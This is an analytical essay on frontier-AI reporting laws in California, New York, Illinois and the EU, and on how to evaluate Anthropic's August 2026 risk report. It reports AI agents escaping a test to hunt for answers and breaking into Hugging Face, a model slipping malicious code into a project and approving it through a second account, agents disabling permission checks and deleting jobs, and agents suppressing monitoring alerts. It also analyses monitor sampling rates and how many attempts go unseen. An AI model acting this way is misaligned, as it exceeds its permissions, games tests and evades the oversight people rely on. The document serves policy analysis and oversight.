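In June 2025, experts advising California's governor wrote in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) that the AI industry had not settled on norms for what to disclose, and they recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". Three months later the governor signed SB 53, and New York and Illinois have since passed laws modelled largely on it. The main duties in these laws apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than a set amount of computing.

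The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires such a developer to publish its safety framework and follow it, and to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments with each new model. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risk from using its models internally, normally every three months. The state keeps these summaries confidential. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, impose nearly the same duties. None of the three requires a developer to forecast what its models will be able to do.

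The European Union does ask for forecasts, but in a voluntary document, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code explains how providers of the most advanced models can meet the EU AI Act's requirements to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may choose another way to comply. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the signatories.

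Signatories divide each severe risk into tiers. They must estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier that any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must include the assumptions behind it. The EU's AI Office receives it without redactions. Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring dated capability forecasts that a regulator could back-test. If a developer estimated 18 to 36 months and reached a higher tier in seven, the AI Office would have both the estimate and the result.

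But the code doesn't require anyone to make that comparison. Signatories may also base their estimates on forecasts they produce jointly with other companies, which would let a developer conceal a more pessimistic private view by reporting the joint forecast.

The code also asks for some of the evidence behind the claims. A developer must explain how it drew out a model's abilities in each relevant test and supply at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Random selection stops the developer from showing only flattering examples, though five samples won't reveal much about a test with thousands of questions.

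The table compares the rules.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Capability forecasts | No | No | No | Yes, for companies that sign the code |
| Internal use | Summary of any risk assessment | Summary of any risk assessment | Summary of any risk assessment | Covered, but the full report is due at release |
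| False statements | Materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk or the framework | Same as California | Same as California | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the European Commission |
| Exception | Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances | Same as California | Same as California | No separate exception, but fines require intent or negligence |
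| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Developers can write one report on internal use for all of these regulators. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues propose a common format in which the most sensitive details go only to governments.

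Illinois is the only state to require audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that California and New York only make developers describe how they use outside assessors. From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year and publish the report, with redactions. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as polluting plants in Gujarat did. The audit covers compliance with the section of the law that includes the ban on false statements, so an auditor may have to judge whether the developer's claims about risk are misleading as well as whether the paperwork is complete.

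### What counts as false, and what it costs

A wrong forecast is not automatically a false statement under the state laws. A developer that says it doesn't expect its models to cross a capability threshold this year, and is wrong, has a defence if it both believed the forecast and had reasonable grounds for it. The defence doesn't cover a developer that sincerely believed a careless estimate, or one that published a defensible figure its own staff had rejected.

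To win a case, the state's attorney general would therefore look for evidence of what the company believed at the time. The best evidence would be internal messages, such as one in which a tester estimated a risk at 10% when the company's published report listed it as 1%. A company is safer in court if its staff never write such estimates down.

The state penalties are tiny relative to these companies' revenue. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum for the main duties to apply, takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. One with $20 billion takes it in every 26 minutes, but could face a European fine of up to $600 million. If that developer could gain $100 million by understating a risk, the maximum European fine would deter it only if it thought the chance of having to pay was at least one in six.

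Lawmakers in California and New York considered larger fines. Late changes to SB 53 reduced the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. New York's law originally allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and an amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even $30 million would be about half a day's revenue for the developer with $20 billion in annual revenue. A company found to have lied about catastrophic risk would probably be hurt more by losing customers and staff than by the fine.

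### Did OpenAI have to report the break-in?

The laws also require developers to report certain incidents, and the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was an early test of that duty. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability when they used an unknown software flaw to get out and look for the test's answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its tests, according to the public broadcaster KQED. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible.

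Of the three state laws, only SB 53 was in force. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of them require actual harm, such as a death or an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if two further conditions hold.

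| Condition | Arnold and Llerena's view of the break-in |
|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | Possibly met, but the models may simply have used every available means, and it was unclear whether they hid anything |
| This happened outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour | Arguably met, since the test was meant to measure hacking skill and not escapes |
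| It showed materially increased catastrophic risk | Hardest to meet, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited |

All three conditions must hold. An investigator can often judge whether an incident shows increased risk only after seeing the details that the report is supposed to supply. The gap was partly deliberate, since the late changes to SB 53 also limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. Even when an incident is reportable, the report needs little more than a date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description. Arnold and Llerena would widen the duty to cover events that are unexpected or that reveal a safety failure, and give regulators the power to ask for more.

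The European code is clearer. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, and send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve it. But the AI Act exempts the testing of models before they go on the market, so OpenAI could argue that the duty did not apply to the unreleased model. The European Commission's enforcement powers also began only in August.

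### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Both laws are far older than SB 53 and don't depend on its definition of an incident. Bonta alleges that about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days, and that OpenAI ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety practices. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

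The allegation closest to false reporting is Bonta's claim that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has tested this claim yet, and the two figures may use different definitions of losing control. If the definitions are the same, OpenAI had publicly disclosed about a third of the incidents.

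OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other states are also pressing the company, and the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states seeking answers about the breach.

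Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities he sued. If a court counted each undisclosed incident as one violation, 53 incidents would cost the two entities $265,000 together. But courts can count violations very differently. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson in a case about surgical mesh, under this law and a similar one on advertising, because the company had sent out so many misleading communications. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it operates.

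A suit like this can encourage or discourage honest reporting, depending on what the court punishes. If OpenAI has to pay for the difference between 80 and 27, other developers will have a reason to publish full counts. But Boone reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosures as evidence, including its October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. If those disclosures help Bonta win, other developers' lawyers will advise against publishing similar ones.

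### Misleading investors

Anthropic has faced a much larger potential penalty since it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* reported a base offering of about $81 billion. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought those shares can sue for their losses if the offering documents contained a materially false statement or left out a fact needed to keep them from being misleading. They don't have to prove that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. The law caps their damages at the offering price, so the theoretical maximum is about $81 billion.

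For statements the company makes after its initial public offering, investors normally have to show that it misled them knowingly or recklessly. In 1995 Congress also protected forecasts that a company labels as forecasts and accompanies with meaningful warnings. That protection doesn't cover initial public offerings, so a capability forecast in Anthropic's offering documents carries more legal risk than the same forecast made a year later.

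In 2018 Google found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' data, and did not announce it. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors that the risks to its business had not materially changed. A federal appeals court allowed the investors' suit to go ahead in 2021, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million. An AI developer that tells investors its agents "could" escape a test, when they already have, might face a similar suit.

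Investors and safety regulators don't need protection from the same errors, however.

| What the company does | Effect on people who bought shares | Effect on a safety regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Overstates what its models will do | They lose money when the truth comes out | It may prepare for a danger too early |
| Understates a dangerous ability | They may lose nothing, since an able model can raise the share price | It misses a danger |
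| Understates the chance of an accident | They lose if an accident or lawsuit lowers the share price | It misses a danger |

Securities law therefore restrains the optimistic forecasts that companies give investors, but does little about a dangerous ability that a developer plays down. Shareholders only partly share the public's interest in preventing accidents, because they can't lose more than the value of their shares. A disaster that cost the public $5 trillion would cost the owners of a $1 trillion company at most a fifth of that. Companies can also protect themselves from liability by listing every imaginable risk, which doesn't help readers judge how likely each one is.

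### Penalties that teach companies not to look

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new test will show its model can help build biological weapons. It would have to report that result, and the resulting delay would cost $100 million. The test therefore has an expected cost of $20 million, plus the testers' pay. If the developer never runs the test, it has nothing to report and can truthfully say it has no evidence that the model can do this. A higher penalty for lying doesn't give the developer a reason to run the test, because it can skip the test without lying.

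The state laws require developers to send summaries of "any" assessment of internal risk, so a developer that makes fewer assessments has less to send. Arnold and Llerena warn that a reporting duty triggered by an assessment rewards companies for skipping the assessment, unless the law sets a minimum standard. Developers must also describe how they assess internal risk in a published framework, and the state can penalize them for not following it. But developers write their own frameworks, so they can reduce their legal risk by keeping them vague.

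The ban on false statements can also discourage companies from speaking at all. A discussion on the forum LessWrong of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that any statement about catastrophic risk could turn out to be misleading, a risk companies avoid by staying silent. A company would still have to publish the required summaries, but its researchers might stop giving frank interviews.

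Since the late 1970s, American chemical companies have had to tell the Environmental Protection Agency when they learn that a product poses a substantial risk. In 1991 the agency offered reduced and capped fines to companies that handed over studies they should already have reported, and it received more than 10,000. The ordinary penalties had evidently not been enough to make companies report those studies. This is evidence that companies hid results, but it doesn't show how many tests they never ran.

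Leniency seems to work best alongside a real chance of getting caught. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) studied companies that reported their own violations of American environmental law. Facilities were more likely to report if the regulator had recently taken enforcement action against them and if they received immunity from prosecution for what they reported. The facilities that came forward may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the calculation above, in which a company confesses when it expects to lose less by confessing than by staying silent.

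Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. The aviation regulator waives the penalty if the mistake was unintentional and the pilot reports it promptly, but accidents and crimes don't qualify. The system has collected more than a million reports. But an AI company may profit from the practices that cause its incidents, whereas a pilot gains nothing from near misses and may die in the next one.

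The AI rules contain a few protections of this kind. Under the European code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the American states keep incident reports out of public records. Neither protection prevents a regulator from acting on the report. A stronger version would reduce the penalty when a developer reports an incident promptly and raise it when investigators find the incident themselves.

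Lawmakers could also punish a missing test more heavily than a bad result. In the example above, a $50 million fine for skipping the biological weapons test would outweigh the $20 million the developer expects to lose by running it. A regulator can easily see that a required test is missing, so the fine doesn't have to make up for a low chance of detection. Similarly, if the law requires each tester to file a written estimate, a company can no longer protect itself by asking staff not to write one. The regulator would still need to check that the developer had run the test properly, since a careless test can miss a danger.

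### Making release depend on approval

A law can also put the burden of proof on the developer by banning a release until a regulator approves it. A company then gains nothing by staying silent, because it can't get approval without proving its case.

For decades, drug companies have had to register trials with the American drug regulator before knowing the results, so the regulator can see failures that medical journals leave out. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) compared 74 registered trials with what appeared in journals. The regulator judged 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of these were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared to have succeeded, while the regulator judged only 51% of all 74 positive. An AI regulator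 could likewise have developers register dangerous-capability tests before running them.

Requiring approval also raises the stakes of every report, as it does for OpenAI's safety cases, so the regulator must be able to check the evidence itself. By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three main proposals, but none had become law. The news outlet Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ in how much they rely on the developer.

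| Proposal | Main difference | Likely effect on reports |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Advanced models need approval before release | Developers must make a case, but have more reason to shade it |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside companies, and developers are liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others | Regulators rely less on the developer's word, and the penalty follows the harm |
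| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | The regulator has no fixed standard to hold a report against |

The liability in the SAFE AI Act has an advantage over a penalty based on what a developer reports. If a company must pay for a break-in whether or not it predicted one, it has a reason to look for the danger beforehand. This incentive is weaker for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

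Approval before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal OpenAI test involving an unreleased model. Evaluators working inside the company might have noticed the weak isolation or the earlier warnings. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and the draft has only one Republican backer.

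## Assess a published AI risk report, step by step

A law can make a developer publish a risk report, but readers still have to decide how much of it to believe. Anthropic's *Risk Report: August 2026* is a good one to practise on, because it contains embarrassing admissions as well as judgements that suit the company. The 186-page report, published on 14 August, covers the company's models up to 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2.

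A reader can put five questions to each finding, in this order:

1. What did the answer cost the company?
2. Is the claim specific enough to be wrong?
3. What evidence supports it, and who produced that evidence?
4. Did anyone outside the company check it?
5. Has the company corrected itself, and in which direction?

Cost comes first because it shows which findings need the most careful reading.

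### The ratings in February and August

Anthropic rates four kinds of catastrophic risk. The ratings are on page 10 of the February report, and the summary in the August report starts on page 9.

| Risk | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developer did not intend | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
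| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low, as a corrected rating for February |
| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Readers should compare the two original reports, because summaries can contain errors. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, says that the rating for automated research "stays" at low, although the table in the February report has "very low". The mistake probably comes from page 11 of the February report, where Anthropic calls all four risks low in a single sentence.

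Neither report includes a rating for hacking, but hacking tests did the most to change the August report. In late July, the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs the models took unauthorized action against real targets on the internet. According to rud.is, Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious one, it tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used a second account to approve its own change. Anthropic raised the misalignment rating mainly because of this test, before it had seen the transcripts.

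### What each answer cost

Anthropic could have left the misalignment rating at "very low". It wrote that its arguments "likely still support" that rating, as The Next Web reported, but raised it to "low" to reflect uncertainty. Senior people at the company had argued for both outcomes. The change brought unwelcome headlines but had fairly small consequences for Anthropic, because under its policy a "low" rating does not trigger a pause or any new safeguard.

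The disclosure about contractors was more damaging to Anthropic. Anthropic hires people through outside vendors to talk to its models and rate their answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on that traffic. A setting meant only for internal use had turned them off, along with the log of what they would have caught. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Many of the vendors had no screening that could have stopped even a poorly resourced attacker. Anthropic could have fixed the fault in April without disclosing it.

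Two other answers suited the company. Anthropic concluded that its models had not crossed the threshold for new kinds of weapons, but it had rewritten that threshold on 26 May, seven weeks before the end of the period the report covers (the change is on page 14). The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may give such attackers significant help, so it would have been hard to deny that they met the old threshold.

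Anthropic says it changed the wording because the new version tracks the danger better. That may be right, since a group that already has experts gains less from a model that only speeds them up. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering nothing else. He also expects any leading developer to reword a threshold that a model has technically crossed if it thinks the model is harmless. Anthropic could have addressed that suspicion by publishing its finding under both wordings.

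The other convenient answer was that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, which could put it over the threshold for automated research. An estimate just below a threshold deserves more suspicion than one far from it, and METR's estimate for October was about double.

### Whether a claim could turn out wrong

The ratings don't include probabilities, so it is hard to imagine an event, short of a catastrophe, that would prove "low" wrong. Anthropic has also used similar words to rate the misalignment risk of models with very different capabilities. In a pilot report on the models of summer 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". February's rating was almost the same. In an April update on Mythos Preview, a far more capable model, Anthropic called the risk very low but higher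 than for previous models.

In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5, which had described the risk as "low" while the body said "very low". Seven weeks later, Anthropic deliberately raised the rating to "low" in its risk report. A reader who saw only the summary's label in June could not have known it was a mistake. If Anthropic had written 0.1% in one place and 1% in the other, readers who noticed the mismatch could at least have seen how large it was.

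Other statements in the August report are much easier to test. Anthropic says it contained a stolen access key within 90 minutes of learning about it, and gives the share of internal traffic that its monitors read. An auditor with the logs could check both claims. Rud.is considers these accounts of incidents more useful than the ratings, which seems right for judging whether the company reports accurately.

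Even a detailed account can rest on a claim that nobody can check. In section 5.2.5, Anthropic describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs. No monitor covered the agents, so the company has no record that could confirm this. It learned of the problem only because the jobs disappeared.

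### What the evidence can bear

The case on misalignment depends heavily on Anthropic's belief that its models can't do much in secret (page 27). A second argument (page 54) is that a model would have to try many times to cause a catastrophe, and the company would probably catch at least one attempt. That argument's strength depends on how much the monitors read. The table uses the sampling rates from rud.is and assumes that each attempt is a single action, sampled independently.

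| Internal traffic | Share a monitor reads | Attempts before a 95% chance that it reads at least one |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact actions in common coding tools | 25% | 11 |
| Written reasoning in other traffic where the model uses tools | 5% | 59 |
| Full exchanges in other traffic where the model uses tools | 0.2% | About 1,500 |
| Full exchanges in all remaining traffic | 0.02% | About 15,000 |

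The argument is fairly strong for the common coding tools, where another monitor also reads all of the model's written reasoning, but it is weak elsewhere. Even when a monitor reads an attempt, it may not recognize it. The monitors are themselves Claude models, and researchers review only about 50 cases a week by hand. Anthropic acknowledges that coverage is incomplete and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring, which it describes only in the unredacted version.

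Anthropic also produced all the evidence that the contractor gap did no harm. It had another of its models, Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had typed and mark high-risk conversations. The model marked 1,197, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which contractors try to get harmful answers so that the company can fix the weakness. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had harmful uses.

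The small sample of red-teaming conversations is the weak point. Anthropic admits in a footnote that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. An attacker in that role would have had an excuse for asking about pathogens, and those conversations would have been among the 378. If 19 of the 378 (5%) had been real attempts to get help with a weapon, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about 20% of the time. Reading all 378 would have taken a few people a few days.

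Anthropic also argues that most of the conversations were short, while real help with a weapon would take weeks of repeated contact. But 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people is an average of 2,660 per person, and a patient person could have split a long project into short conversations. The company's conclusion that harm was very unlikely still seems reasonable, because few people want to build such a weapon and fewer would take this route. This reasoning relies more on general knowledge about attackers than on what the search found.

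### Who looked from outside

Two months after publication, three METR researchers reviewed the misalignment section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could therefore judge whether the argument held together, but had no other records to check the facts against. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes in response to its comments but changed none of their conclusions.

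Another METR employee had spent three weeks in February and March trying to get past the monitoring and had found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. This is better evidence than a review of the text, because it shows what happens when someone tries to evade the monitors. But the test came before Mythos 5 and Model 2.

Anthropic also published a review by one of the models under assessment (page 72). It gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The model took 24 minutes. Its review noted its conflict of interest, described the section as largely faithful, and made three criticisms:

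- One part was more reassuring than the full record supported.
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, so some of the tests had leaked into what the models learned from.
- Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about the models' behaviour, when it could have published a less detailed version.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time. It published without doing so. The review was not independent, since Anthropic trained the reviewer and chose the question. But the reviewer had access to internal records that METR lacked, and an outside auditor can use its criticisms to decide what to examine first.

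### Which way the corrections went

Anthropic changed several earlier statements in August. Whether a change favored the company depended on what it was correcting, and the corrections prompted by new facts were unfavorable. February's report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so Anthropic raised its risk rating for February from "very low" to "low". It added that the discovery made it more likely that similar problems exist that it does not know about.

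The change in the weapons definition, by contrast, reduced the chance of a finding that would hurt the company. One such change is weak evidence of a pattern, because thresholds written before anyone had faced the problem often need better wording. Readers should count the changes in each direction over several reports. If a company keeps finding its old thresholds too strict and never too loose, the changes probably serve its own interests.

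### What an unwelcome disclosure is worth

The admissions in the August report, including the 133 million unfiltered exchanges, count against the idea that Anthropic slants every statement in its own favour. Mowshowitz was sceptical of these reports at first but now thinks he was wrong, because the company revealed alarming things it did not have to. His view assumes that Anthropic is not silently leaving out the worst.

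The disclosures alone can't show whether that condition holds. Suppose one company has had five embarrassing incidents and publishes 90% of them, while another has had 15 and publishes 30%. Both will publish four or five, and their reports will look equally frank. To tell the companies apart, readers need another source of information about incidents. If outsiders later uncover ten incidents from the period and the company had already published eight of them, its record is good. If it had published only two, its other admissions shouldn't reassure readers.

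Members of Congress have been asking about the same gap. On 30 July Anthropic reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three cases in which its models broke into real computer systems, because a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. In a follow-up letter published by the office of Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, the lawmakers list questions that they say the company did not fully answer. The questions include which models and dates the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic can now affirm that the three incidents are the only ones.

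A company may also have reasons other than candour to disclose. California forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so once Anthropic knew about the contractor gap, leaving February's rating uncorrected carried a legal risk. Anthropic had also repaired the fault four months before it published. Admitting a fault that is still open does a company more harm and may be dangerous, so readers should expect fewer such admissions.

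Anthropic's account of Model 2 is a milder case. Anthropic told Axios that it often trains exploratory models it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). It didn't have to describe the model in such detail, and the details leave the size of the advance unclear. Model 2 scored 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general index, which Mowshowitz puts at about a month of progress. On a test of how well models can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Because Anthropic published both figures, readers can see that the general index may understate the gain in the ability that matters most for automated research.

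### The same questions for OpenAI and Google

Readers can apply the same five questions more quickly to OpenAI's November account of its safety cases and its autumn pause, and to Google's October safety report on Gemini 4 Argon.

| Question | OpenAI, November 2026 | Google, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What did the answer cost? | OpenAI admitted that a research model had reached the internet and that it had stopped its most advanced work for 11 days | Little, since "no significant" speed-up of AI research is the answer that suits a company facing regulators |
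| Could it be wrong? | Yes, because it gives the dates of the pause | Only if readers know how large a speed-up counts as significant |
| Who produced the evidence? | OpenAI | Google |
| Did outsiders check? | METR investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face, a separate incident | METR's spring assessment covered Google's earlier internal models |
| Any correction? | California alleges that OpenAI had disclosed 27 of more than 80 losses of control | The lab's chief later called AI's help in building AI a major factor in its gains |

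OpenAI does better on detail and on disclosing things that could hurt it. Its account is incomplete, which it could fix by publishing a full count with a definition of losing control. Google's finding may well be true, but publishing it did the company no harm and it has no stated cut-off, so it should persuade a reader less than Anthropic's admission about its contractors.

### An older complaint, and a grade

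In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices, published *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a review of what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had reported about tests for dangerous abilities. The models often scored well, and the companies usually did not explain why such scores meant the models were safe. He also argued that the tests did not bring out the models' best performance, and that the companies shared too little for outsiders to judge how much this mattered.

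Anthropic has since answered part of the complaint, for example by publishing the test cut-off that Opus 4.6 narrowly exceeded. By August, Anthropic's clearest tests no longer registered any improvement, and the company told readers it was less confident than before. So readers can now see the gap between evidence and conclusion more easily, but the gap remains. Even with the changes Anthropic planned to make, METR did not think February's section on automated research adequately supported its conclusion.

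Readers without time for a 186-page report may prefer the grades in the AI Safety Index, for which a panel of experts marks companies on their safety practices. Its publisher is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against an unchecked race to build more powerful AI. Anthropic got a C+ in both the July and December 2025 editions, while OpenAI rose from C to C+ and Google DeepMind from C− to C. The marks cover much more than risk reports, including governance and long-term planning, so they can show which companies share more information than others, but not whether a particular finding is true. For example, Anthropic got both C+ grades during the eleven months when its contractors were working without the biological weapons filters, a problem the company had not yet noticed.
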